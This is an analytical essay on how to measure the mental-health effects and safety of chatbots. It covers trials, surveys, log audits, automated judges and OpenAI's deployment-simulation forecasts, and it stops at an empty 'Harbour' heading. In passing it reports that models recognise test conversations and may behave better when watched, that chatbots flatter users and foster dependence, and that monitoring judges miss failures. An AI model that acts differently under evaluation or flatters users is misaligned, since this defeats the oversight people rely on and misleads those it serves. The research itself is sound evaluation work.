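Chatbot users can be better off than they were before and still worse off than they would have been without the chatbot. If their distress falls by 5 points, someone who looked only at them would credit the chatbot with the whole drop. But if evenings with a close friend would have lowered distress by 6 points, people who gave those up for the chatbot are 1 point worse off than they would have been, even though they feel better than before and would probably say so in a survey.

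Tappin accepts that different purposes call for different comparisons. But to learn how chatbots affect society, researchers need to compare them with what people would otherwise do, which is usually a mixture of things. For example, a chatbot might be 3 points better than waiting and 1 point better than talking to a stranger. If 70% of users would have waited and 30% would have talked to a stranger, the average benefit is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4 points.

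Nobody knows what mix of things users would have done without a chatbot. About a third of the people in Ajmani's survey turned to one in a crisis because nobody else was available, and for them the waiting list may be the fairer comparison. Martin's sister was asleep at half past one in the morning. Without the chatbot, he might have written to her in his own words or sent nothing, and she would not have received the odd message that led her to ring him. Tappin suggests borrowing methods from social media research, such as time-use diaries and experiments in which people give up the product for a while. The answer may also change as chatbots spread, because the friend someone would have phoned could be busy talking to a chatbot too.

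### Why heavy users tend to be unhappier

Surveys often find that people who rely heavily on chatbots for company feel worse than other users. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, the link between companionship use and low well-being was stronger among Character.AI users who used the chatbots more intensively. The researchers suggest that relying on a chatbot may build a habit of turning to it instead of to people, or that people who already feel low may seek more of its company. Something else could also cause both the heavy use and the low well-being. For example, a woman who moves to a city where she knows nobody may become unhappy and also have more free evenings to spend on Character.AI, in which case quitting the app wouldn't end her isolation.

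Headlines often give one explanation for a survey result when a single survey can't rule out the others. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. A survey would find the same pattern if companions had no effect and the loneliest people sought the most support.

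Following people over time helps identify causes, because a cause has to come before its effect. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. They found signs of causation in both directions, but on different measures. Increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a significant loss of connection.

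In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn calls it intuitive that lonely people turn to AI, and more surprising that doing so might make them lonelier. The evidence that AI use increases loneliness depends on one survey question, and Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory. This evidence is a good reason to run a trial, but it isn't enough to conclude that chatbots make people lonely.

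Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. They argue that sustained use goes with lower well-being mainly because it displaces time with other people. But after they adjusted for earlier well-being and current use, intensity of use at the start had no direct link with well-being a year later. Lower well-being was linked to use at the second survey, but they measured that use, time spent with people and well-being all at once, so the order of events is unknown.

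Spending less time with people also explains less of the link between chatbot use and lower well-being than Zhang and colleagues suggest. Someone whose use was one standard deviation more intense had well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower through spending less time with people, and 0.06 lower for other reasons. Time with people therefore accounts for between a quarter and a third of the link. Zhang and colleagues probably call it the main explanation because the 0.06 estimate was not statistically significant, but it is still the larger of the two estimates.

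Nearly 63% of the participants dropped out, most of them because they had left the recruitment website. Heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return, so the second survey may have missed heavy users who were doing well. The researchers adjusted for dropout but acknowledge that no adjustment can fully recover the missing answers.

### Better than waiting

In a randomised trial, unhappy people can't choose to be in the group that uses the chatbot. The best-known trial tested Therabot, a purpose-built chatbot from Dartmouth College. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that the researchers recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

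On a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, the Therabot group improved by 6.13 points and the waiting-list group by 2.63, a difference of 3.5 points. Four weeks later the difference was 3.7 points. Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot. The researchers note that a fall of 5 points is clinically meaningful, and the Therabot group passed that mark, but the waiting-list group improved over two-fifths as much without the chatbot.

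Tappin reports that the waiting list drew criticism because knowing that help exists but having to wait for it can itself be stressful. The people waiting improved on average, so any harm from waiting did not outweigh their recovery, though they might have recovered more if nobody had promised them help.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) emphasises that participants could trust and communicate with Therabot about as well as with a mental health professional. The trial had no group that saw a therapist instead, so it can't show that the two work equally well. Staff also checked Therabot's replies after it sent them. According to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, they intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct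 inappropriate replies such as medical advice. The trial therefore measured the effect of Therabot and staff supervision together. Without that supervision, Therabot might do as well for most people but much worse for a few.

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatMind, a purpose-built therapy app, with ordinary ChatGPT and with no chatbot, in 147 participants over three weeks. On one depression scale, both chatbot groups improved more than the group with no chatbot, by 0.47 standard deviations for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. Neither chatbot had a detectable effect on a second depression scale, on anxiety or on well-being. The two chatbots didn't differ significantly on any measure.

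ChatMind looks moderately useful compared with nothing, but possibly no more useful than a free chatbot. The trial was too small to rule out a modest advantage for either chatbot over the other, and only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all their sessions. The third group was effectively a waiting list, because its members had signed up for ChatMind and got access when the trial ended. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, a review from October 2026, calls for larger trials, ideally with an active alternative for the comparison group.

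### When everyone gets a chatbot

Other trials give every participant a chatbot and vary what it does or what people discuss with it. Researchers can then hide which version each person has, so that the hope of getting better can't explain the result. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a two-week trial of this kind, in which 160 people used either a generative or a rules-based version of the Woebot app.

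Three trials from 2025 are much larger. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The other two trials come from AISI, the British government institute. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of advice on personal problems. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of chatbots that try to form a bond with the user.

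| Trial | People and contact | What the researchers varied | Effect on mood, loneliness or well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people, at least five minutes a day for four weeks | Text or voice; personal, impersonal or free choice of topics | Personal topics left people slightly lonelier than a free choice did |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 people, one 20-minute conversation | Advice on a personal problem, or a chat about hobbies | Advice slightly worse straight afterwards, no difference two to three weeks later |
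| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 people, five to ten minutes each weekday for four weeks | How strongly the chatbot sought a relationship; emotional or political topics; memory | Relationship-seeking versions improved mood during conversations but not emotional or social health after a month; emotional topics left emotional health slightly worse than political ones did |

In the OpenAI and MIT trial, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks, but also socialised slightly less. Everyone had ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether it caused either change, and Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned who got a chatbot with a voice and which topics participants discussed, but participants chose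 how long to talk. As in a survey, this means the link with daily use can't show that longer use caused these outcomes.

Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues, in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, object that lonelier people may have used the chatbot more. They imagine a heavy user who starts with the maximum loneliness score of 32 and improves to 22. He would still be lonelier than most participants, so they argue the analysis would associate his heavy use with loneliness. The example doesn't work because the trial's analysis adjusted for participants' initial loneliness. On the trial's figures, Fang and colleagues' model would predict a final score of about 30 for him, so a score of 22 would count in the chatbot's favour.

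Another form of the objection is sound. A man whose marriage broke up in the second week might become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, and researchers could not adjust for that using a questionnaire from the start of the month. Ophir and colleagues also caution that a lack of clear evidence of harm is not evidence of safety.

In the trial of personal advice, 75.6% of participants who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o later reported following its advice. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that the advice did not improve participants' well-being. This is true when compared with chatting about hobbies, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether either conversation was better than none. By the follow-up, well-being in both groups had returned to roughly its starting level.

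This trial also shows how misleading the data would be without a comparison group. People who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it, but people who followed advice about their hobbies improved at least as much. Those who were ready to make changes were probably going to feel better anyway. About 6% to 8% of participants became clearly more depressed or anxious, and the proportion was much the same in every group. Yet a case report could have presented any one of them as someone who got worse after taking a chatbot's advice.

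Kirk and colleagues adjusted the internal workings of a Llama model in steps to make it warmer or more distant. Warmer versions improved people's mood during conversations, but this effect shrank over the weeks, and after a month there was no difference in people's emotional or social health. Warmer versions also made people more attached. On a 100-point scale, sadness at the end of conversations was about 6 points higher with versions that sought a relationship than with those that avoided one.

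The researchers also classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependence, because they came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. That percentage is weak evidence on its own, because a quarter of people would have met this definition if wanting and liking had each risen or fallen at random. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one, about one more showed these signs.

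People who discussed emotional subjects with the chatbot for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than people who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues also studied 1,506 other people who talked to the chatbot only once. Compared with them, the emotional group did no worse and the political group did better. This comparison is weaker because people were not randomly assigned between the two studies, but it suggests that the emotional conversations missed a possible benefit more than they caused harm.

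### Fifteen minutes or two weeks with a stranger

The loneliness experiments come closest to comparing chatbots with several alternatives at once. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2026), as Tappin describes it, participants spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3 or an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube, or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount with the chatbot and the stranger, and did not fall in the other two groups. In a week-long experiment, people assigned to talk to GPT-4 were less lonely on most days than people who weren't. In another, GPT-4 reduced loneliness more than journaling did.

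Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes a comment that AI companions can reduce loneliness "on par with human interactions". The human in that comparison was a stranger the participant would probably never meet again. Tappin, who also criticises some of the design and analysis, points out that the experiments did not compare chatbots with time spent with friends or family, a comparison that could easily make a chatbot look harmful.

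Effects measured after a single conversation may not last. Li's *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* tested whether daily use reduces loneliness. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes the trial, in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a fellow student they didn't know, chatting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam was no better than the journal at reducing loneliness, although students were in a less negative mood after chatting with it than after writing.

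Both sets of results can be right. A conversation with a chatbot may ease loneliness for an hour without changing how lonely someone is two weeks later, whereas texting another person over that time can start a friendship. Students in the texting group were also the most likely to continue after the trial ended.

The chatbot, Sam, expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a controlled audit that scored empathy would have rated it higher. But the students' loneliness improved only with human partners. Li suggests that the difference comes from being able to give support as well as receive it, which fits the finding that students were more likely to reciprocate with a person.

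The result may not apply to people with fewer alternatives. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, notes that students have many chances to meet people and that AI companions could be more valuable to someone isolated, such as an elderly adult. The researchers also had to supply a willing partner who texted every day.

### Flattery, and who else might have answered

Tappin describes a study in the journal Science that tested whether flattering chatbots harm people's judgement. Participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Half got one that flattered and agreed with them, and half got one that didn't. Those with the flattering chatbot were more likely to think they were in the right and less likely to think they should apologise. The researchers also found that chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, and concluded that AI flattery is "both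 prevalent and harmful".

Participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot, so the experiments are strong evidence that a chatbot's attitude changes people's judgements. Tappin agrees that they are well designed to test this but objects to the wider conclusion. In one experiment, the researchers told the less flattering chatbot to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The humans in the 49% figure were advice columnists and strangers on Reddit, but most people with a grievance would more likely take it to a spouse or a friend, who might flatter them at least as much as the chatbot.

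A difference between two chatbots' results also can't show which chatbot changed people's confidence that they were right. Suppose participants began by rating that confidence at 5 out of 7, and ended at 5 after the flattering chatbot and at 4 after the disapproving one. The flattering chatbot would have left their confidence unchanged, yet the results would show the same kind of difference. Adding a group that discussed the conflict with nobody would help show which chatbot had the effect, and adding a group that discussed it with a friend would answer Tappin's objection.

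Comparing two versions of a chatbot is the right test for a company deciding how agreeable to make it, though the company would never release a version that condemns its users. In the experiments, willingness to apologise also counts as the better outcome, which is reasonable on average but wrong for some people. For example, Isabel, whom Siddals interviewed about her violent family, felt freed by advice to keep her distance from them.

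The same uncertainty affects the EU's AI Act, which prohibits manipulative AI that leads people to harmful decisions they "would not have otherwise taken". As far as Tappin can tell, neither the Act nor its guidelines specify whether "otherwise" means without any AI, with a different version of the AI, or with advice from someone else.

### Harms that trials are too small to find

Trials are good at measuring common, moderate changes, but the harms that worry people most are rare and severe. Suppose a harm such as a suicide attempt happens to one person in 10,000 during a trial without a chatbot, and chatbot use doubles the risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a trial needs approximately:

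people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.0001, the risk without the chatbot, and p₂ is 0.0002, the risk with it. The trial would need about 235,000 people per group, or 470,000 in total, roughly 200 times as many as took part in the trial of personal advice. Even then, we would expect only about 24 cases in the group without the chatbot and 47 in the group with it. If the risk of one in 10,000 is for a whole year and the trial lasts four weeks, it would need about 6 million people in total.

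Existing trials therefore provide almost no evidence about harms this rare. In the advice trial, about 2,050 people discussed a personal problem. Even at the doubled risk, there would be a 66% chance that none of them suffered this kind of harm. Kuta and colleagues report no safety incidents, but only 104 of their participants were assigned a chatbot. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with an incident in nearly 3% of users.

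An average can also hide harm that isn't especially rare. If 99% of users improve by 0.2 points and 1% get worse by 20, the average change is almost zero, and researchers who published only averages would report no effect. They can check for this by counting the people in each group who got much worse, as Luettgau and colleagues did for depression and anxiety.

Trials often leave out the people most likely to be harmed. Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, to reduce the risk of distress. When researchers do include people with serious symptoms, they have a duty to protect them. Staff checked Therabot's replies. In the advice trial, a filter replaced potentially harmful messages before participants saw them. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one such message. These precautions were right, but they mean the trials tested a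 safer product than the one most people use.

Trials are also short, and participants often use the chatbot lightly. In the month-long OpenAI and MIT trial, people averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. Some users in Moore's logs talked to chatbots for months. A trial like this can't show what happens to someone who spends every evening with a companion chatbot for a year, and an ethics committee is unlikely to let researchers assign people to do that.

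A chatbot may no longer be available by the time a trial of it is published. The advice trial took place in July 2025 and used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. Participants in the trial by Kuta and colleagues also used GPT-4o. That trial finished recruiting in February 2025 and was published in April 2026. Neither trial can show whether GPT-4o's successors leave people better or worse off.

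## How to combine the evidence

Claims about chatbot safety differ in the evidence they need, so it helps to start from the claim and work back to the method.

| Claim | Evidence that can support it | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| "This model can fail in this way" | One repeatable failure in a controlled audit, or one real conversation | Complaints without a transcript |
| "Failures are rare in use" | A log audit that includes a random sample and divides failures by at-risk conversations | Test scores, or failures among flagged conversations only |
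| "Users find it helpful" | Surveys and interviews that include people who gave up on it | Ratings from regular users |
| "It improves symptoms" | A randomised trial against a realistic alternative | Satisfaction, or scores before and after with no comparison group |
| "It causes severe harm" | Case reports to raise the suspicion, then records of very large numbers of users and similar non-users | Case reports alone |

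A single transcript can settle the first claim, while the last may require data on millions of people. Disproving a claim can also take more evidence than supporting it. No number of passed tests proves that a model can't fail in a certain way, and small trials can't rule out rare harms.

### When agreement means something

Triangulation means using several methods with different weaknesses to answer one question. If their results agree, a shared mistake is unlikely to be the reason.

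Suppose two methods each pick the safer of two chatbots correctly 80% of the time, and nobody has a reason beforehand to favour either chatbot. If both methods pick chatbot A, and their mistakes are unrelated, then:

odds that A is safer, after one method = 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 to 1

odds after both methods = 4 × 4 = 16 to 1

The probability that A is safer rises from 80% to 94%. But if the second method makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the probability stays at 80%, and adding a third or fourth such method wouldn't change it.

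The evidence that one bad reply leads to more is a good example of triangulation, because it comes from both Weilnhammer's experiment with simulated users and Mehta's analysis of real logs. A user's week without sleep might explain the pattern in the logs but not in the simulations. The simulated users were told to look for trouble, which might have exaggerated the effect in the experiment but didn't affect the real users.

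Agreement between the tests and the logs is much weaker evidence when the same automated judge scores both, because its mistakes can affect both. Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, checked a judge against human raters on 100 conversations that clinicians had invented. The judge found all 21 conversations in which the user showed thoughts of self-harm, but only 17 of the 23 in which the chatbot responded badly to such thoughts. With so few cases, the true share of bad responses it would catch could be anywhere from 54% to 90%.

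A judge that often overlooks missed hints can favour the wrong chatbot in both the controlled audit and the log audit. Suppose chatbot A fails in 10% of at-risk conversations, always blatantly, and the judge catches every failure. Chatbot B fails in 15%, mostly by missing hints, and the judge catches a third of its failures. The measured failure rates in the controlled audit are then 10% for A and 5% for B, and they will be about the same in the log audit if real users get similar replies. The two audits seem to confirm independently that B is safer, although B fails more often.

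A second judge from another company helps only if it misses different problems than the first. Having clinicians read some of the conversations that the first judge passed would help more, although they may make some of the same mistakes, such as relying too much on crisis hotline numbers.

### Tests built from real use

Researchers can make tests more like real use by basing them on real material. One reason to do so is that models can often recognise a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations from each standard test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. The standard tests covered coding, mathematics and misbehaviour such as cheating, so the figure may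 be lower for clinicians' scripts about distress. But a model that behaves better when it detects a test would get a misleadingly good score on any subject.

Researchers can take the wording for a test from chat logs and use interviews to learn what people left out. A researcher might interview people like Martin and learn that they often raise dark thoughts while asking for something practical. Clinicians could then write a few hundred practical requests that include such remarks, and ask the interviewees which replies would have led them to answer honestly. Moore's group released 725 excerpts from delusional conversations for testing chatbots. These provide real wording but don't include interviews.

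Tests of this kind can favour a new model, as OpenAI's hard tests did, if researchers choose only conversations that an earlier model handled badly. Researchers should also include ordinary conversations, and keep some of the test material private so that developers can't train on it.

### One product and one set of criteria

*Beyond Simulations* tested Ash and audited its logs, but the two sets of results can't be compared because they counted different faults with different safeguards running. A better design would use the same version of the product, with the same safeguards, for both the tests and the audit, and score both against the same criteria. Clinicians would read a mixture of test conversations and real ones without knowing which were which. Repeating the tests with the safeguards off would show how much the safeguards contribute.

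Researchers could then use the logs to weight the tests. A controlled audit can estimate how often a chatbot fails with each kind of message, and a random sample of logs can estimate how common each kind is:

expected failure rate = sum over kinds of message of (share of at-risk conversations × failure rate in tests)

Suppose 70% of at-risk conversations contain an explicit statement, 25% a hint and 5% private slang, and the chatbot fails in 2%, 40% and 60% of them, respectively. The expected failure rate is 1.4% + 10% + 3% = 14.4%. A test with equal numbers of each kind would give 34%, even though the chatbot replied in the same way.

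The weighted figure is a prediction that clinicians can check by auditing the logs. If they find failures in only 3% of real at-risk conversations, either the test messages are harder than the real ones or the audit is missing failures. Reading a few dozen real hints would probably show which explanation is right. The weights also show how much of the gap between 34% and 3% comes from the mix of messages.

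### Reading what the filter ignored

A log audit that relies on flagged conversations needs a random sample of the rest. The two samples combine like this:

total failures = flagged conversations × failure rate among them + unflagged conversations × failure rate among them

Suppose an app has 1,000,000 conversations and a filter flags 20,000. Clinicians read 1,000 of the flagged conversations and find 30 failures, which implies about 600 among all those flagged. They also read 2,000 of the 980,000 unflagged conversations and find one failure, which implies another 490. That one conversation nearly doubles the estimated total, but the figure of 490 is very unreliable, since the number of failures in unflagged conversations could be anything from about 12 to 2,700.

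A middle group makes the estimate much steadier. The researchers could set a second filter to pick up faint signs, such as remarks about being a burden, and flag 50,000 more conversations. If nearly all the missed failures are in that group, clinicians who read 1,000 of them would find about ten failures, and the plausible range would shrink to roughly 240 to 920. They should still read some of the remaining 930,000, because both filters may miss the same things. Williams and colleagues propose a similar method for rare failures, in which researchers oversample risky conversations and then correct for the oversampling.

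### Following people after the chat

To learn what happens after a conversation, researchers have to link the chat log to other data about the user, with the user's consent. *Beyond Her* did this with questionnaires. A larger study could invite users when they open an account, before they have had good or bad experiences with the chatbot, and ask separately for permission to analyse their chats, to contact them and to look at their health records.

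If 100,000 people agreed and 1% of them showed signs of risk in a month, the chatbot would have 1,000 at-risk users. If it mishandled 2% of those cases, interviewers could try to reach all 20 people within days, along with 20 others in similar danger who got good replies. Twenty people are far too few to measure an effect on suicide attempts, but their accounts could show how they took the replies, which neither an audit nor a health record can.

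Comparing people who got bad replies with people who got good ones can mislead, because sicker people have harder conversations. Companies can avoid this problem because they often give an update to a random group of users first. If those users and the others have agreed to follow-up, any difference between the groups' later well-being that is larger than chance would explain comes from the update. This comparison would not show whether either version was better than no chatbot.

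The need for consent limits all of this evidence, because people who fear losing their job or their children over a disclosure are likely to refuse, and they may be among those at most risk. Researchers also need a plan for what to do when they learn from a log or an interview that someone is in danger now.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Deployment simulation, a method from OpenAI, uses real conversations with an old model to forecast how a new one will behave after release. Williams and colleagues pick user messages at random from recent conversations and delete everything after each one. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated judge checks each reply for a list of faults, and the share of replies with a fault is the forecast. After the release, the same judge checks replies from real use, so the researchers can compare the forecast with the actual share.

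Unlike controlled audits, the method uses a mix of conversations close to real use and gives the model few clues that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same rate as for real ones.

The researchers tested the method on 20 kinds of fault in GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026. They finalized their forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the live results. Three of the faults matter most for emotional support: encouraging harmful dependence, reinforcing delusional or manic beliefs, and giving unsafe help with self-harm or suicide.

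| Fault, per 100,000 replies | Old model in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

Williams and colleagues measure error by dividing the larger of the forecast and the real rate by the smaller, which gives factors of 3.0, 1.7 and 1.5 here. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the old model would have been more accurate in all three rows. The forecast for dependence was the most serious error, because it predicted a slight decrease in a fault that became two and a half times as common.

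Chance may explain part of this. The replay probably used about 200,000 conversations, so a forecast of 3.1 per 100,000 would be based on only about six bad replies, and a true rate of 5.2 could easily produce that number. The forecast for dependence would be based on about 21, and chance could not explain the gap between that forecast and a true rate of 32.1. The paper attributes most of its largest errors to differences between the replay and the live product, which engineers may be able to fix.

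The replay method did better across all kinds of fault. Its median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI, and its worst was a factor of 21, for a fault in which the model used its web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. Replay and OpenAI's tests with difficult prompts both made predictions in 13 cases where a fault's real rate changed by at least half. Replay got the direction of the change right in 12 of them, and the tests got it right in seven. For GPT-5.4 as a whole, the replay forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming no change.

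Many forecasts closely match the live rates, which is evidence that the replay resembles real use. Because the same judge scored both, the match is not evidence that the judge is right. If the judge missed half of the bad replies in both the replay and real use, the forecasts and live rates would still match.

### The forecast for GPT-5.6

OpenAI used this method in July 2026 to forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would break the company's mental health rules roughly 40% less often than GPT-5.5 (in about 0.02% of replies, down from 0.03%). It also reports a median error factor of 1.2 across categories, which it calculated by replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5 and comparing the result with that model's real rate. The 1.2 therefore measures how faithfully the replay reproduces a model already in use, not how accurate the forecast is. It leaves out the error from changes in what users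 write after a release. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecast for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the method in the meantime.

The fall passed a statistical test, but a lenient one that would find a difference about one time in ten when none existed, and the company ran it on each category without correcting for the number of categories. Williams and colleagues also applied the method to GPT-5.2 in hindsight. It predicted that unsafe help with self-harm would fall from 7.3 to 1.3 per 100,000 replies, but in real use the rate fell only from 5.5 to 5.0. The forecast for GPT-5.6 is therefore a reason to expect some improvement in mental health replies, but the figure of 40% deserves little weight until OpenAI publishes the rate in real use for comparison.

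OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports mental health tests with simulated users, in which GPT-6 Sol and Luna did about as well as their predecessors. It also applies deployment simulation to the company's own coding work. In the replayed coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test 8.83% of the time, compared with 0.75% in the original work, which several models had done. If newer models also notice replays of emotional conversations, deployment simulation will lose one of its main advantages.

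The other limits matter more for emotional support. The new model writes a single reply and no user responds to it, so a replay can't show whether the user would have felt dismissed and left, or grown more dependent over a month. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful gain from simulating more turns, but they judged the gain by how well the forecasts matched rates of bad replies, not by what happened to users. Every earlier reply in the conversation also comes from the old model, so a replay can't show whether the new model would have steered the conversation away from danger sooner.

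The conversations come only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study also left out conversations with attached files and temporary chats, which people may well choose for their most private subjects. It covered only the slower "Thinking" versions of the models, although OpenAI says most use happens at the lowest reasoning settings. The method also cannot measure faults rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

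The judge's criteria are also a limitation. The self-harm category covers unsafe help, so if OpenAI replayed Martin's conversation and the new model drafted another warm message without asking about his remark, the reply would probably pass.

Outside researchers can run a rougher version of this test without a company's permission. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations, and they correctly identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough to detect a large change in a common fault.

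### An order of work

Each method is most useful at a particular stage. A company should write down beforehand what result would make it stop. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain away a bad result when a launch date is close.

| Stage | Evidence to collect | Reason to stop or go back |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Controlled audit of the whole product with its safeguards on; replay of recent conversations | The product repeatedly encourages suicide, supplies a method or urges someone to act on a delusion, in response to messages a real user might send |
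| Limited release to a random share of adults | Comparison with the old model; clinicians read flagged and random conversations; early interviews | More bad replies in at-risk conversations than with the old model, or too few such conversations to tell |
| Full release | Regular log audits; the controlled audit again after every update; reports of incidents | A new kind of severe failure, or a failure rate that keeps rising |
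| During full release | Trials and linked follow-up | People end up worse off than the comparison group |

A product that claims to treat depression should go through a controlled trial before full release, because that claim needs trial evidence. Judging the safety of a general-purpose chatbot can't wait for a trial, because people will confide in the chatbot whatever its maker says, and a trial may take longer than the model stays on the market.

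A low average score need not stop a release if the chatbot loses points for something the company can fix later, such as leaving out disclaimers. But a single repeatable failure of the kind in the table's first row should stop a release even if the average is 99%, because a company with a billion users can expect someone to trigger the failure within days.

Results will often conflict. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, the new version did worse on self-harm with simulated users but no worse with real ones. A set of difficult cases about teenagers also showed no significant change (97.7% to 98.7%). Averaging these results would be a mistake because they measure different things. The result with simulated users is evidence that the model performs worse under sustained pressure, while the experiments with real users are evidence about ordinary conversations.

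The live result is reassuring only if the experiments included enough at-risk conversations. In the tests, the failure rate rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size, each group would need about 220 at-risk conversations, by the formula for trial size. If failures in real use were ten times rarer but also tripled, each group would need about 2,400. OpenAI has reported that 0.15% of users show explicit suicidal signs in a given week. At that rate, collecting 2,400 at-risk conversations in one week would require about 1.6 million users per group.

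When a new model does significantly worse on a test but a live experiment finds no problem, the company should hold the release until the experiment is large enough to have detected the problem, unless the old model is more dangerous in some other way. A company with more than a billion users can run an experiment that large. When the live results are worse but the tests are fine, the company should return to the old model immediately, because users are already getting the bad replies.

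### How evidence ages

A research team can rerun a controlled audit on a new model within days. Interviews and trials take months or years, and their results usually apply to a model that most people have stopped using. A company can repeat log audits every month, but only after people have used the model.

Even a failure rate measured in live use can change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical fault varied more from week to week under one model than it changed from one model to the next. Changes in the model's standing instructions and in what people ask about may explain part of this variation. An audit of a single month's logs is therefore a poor basis for saying that a new model is safer than the last.

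Audits can keep a trial's results useful for a little longer. If researchers still have access to the model from the trial, they can run the same audit on it and its successor. The trial's result is more likely to apply to the successor if both models behave similarly in the ways that seemed to matter, such as encouraging people to see friends. This inference is weak when nobody knows which behaviours mattered. In the student trial, texting a stranger reduced loneliness and using the chatbot did not, even though the chatbot's replies were more empathetic.

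Findings about people probably remain valid longer than findings about models. Users told Varadarajan's team that they turned to a chatbot because they did not want to burden anyone. A new version of ChatGPT won't change that reason, though it may affect what happens to users after they turn to it.

### What regulators ask for

Existing rules produce some of this evidence but leave large gaps. In November 2025 a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advisory committee on digital health met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI, including the evidence makers should provide before approval and the monitoring they should do afterwards. Such a process can lead companies to run trials that measure symptoms, which they otherwise have little reason to do. But the committee only advises, and the FDA's device rules apply according to what a maker intends its product for, so they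 may not cover a general-purpose assistant that people happen to confide in.

US state laws mainly require procedures. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Compliance is evidence that a safeguard exists, but an outside team would need a controlled audit to find out whether it works.

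California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must publish their crisis protocol, and from July 2027 they must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. These reports will provide real-world evidence from companies that have published little of it, but without the number of users at risk, the count can't show what share of them were referred. A report of 50,000 referrals could come from an app that reached nearly everyone in danger, one that reached a tenth of them, or one that showed a crisis banner to thousands of people who were joking. An operator could also raise its count by making its filter more sensitive, without helping any more people at risk.

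Such reports would be much more useful if they estimated how many at-risk conversations there were and included what outside clinicians found when they read a random sample of conversations. Neither addition would show whether users were better off. To find that out, a regulator would have to require trials or linked follow-up, or give independent researchers the access they need to run them.

### A verdict on Harbour

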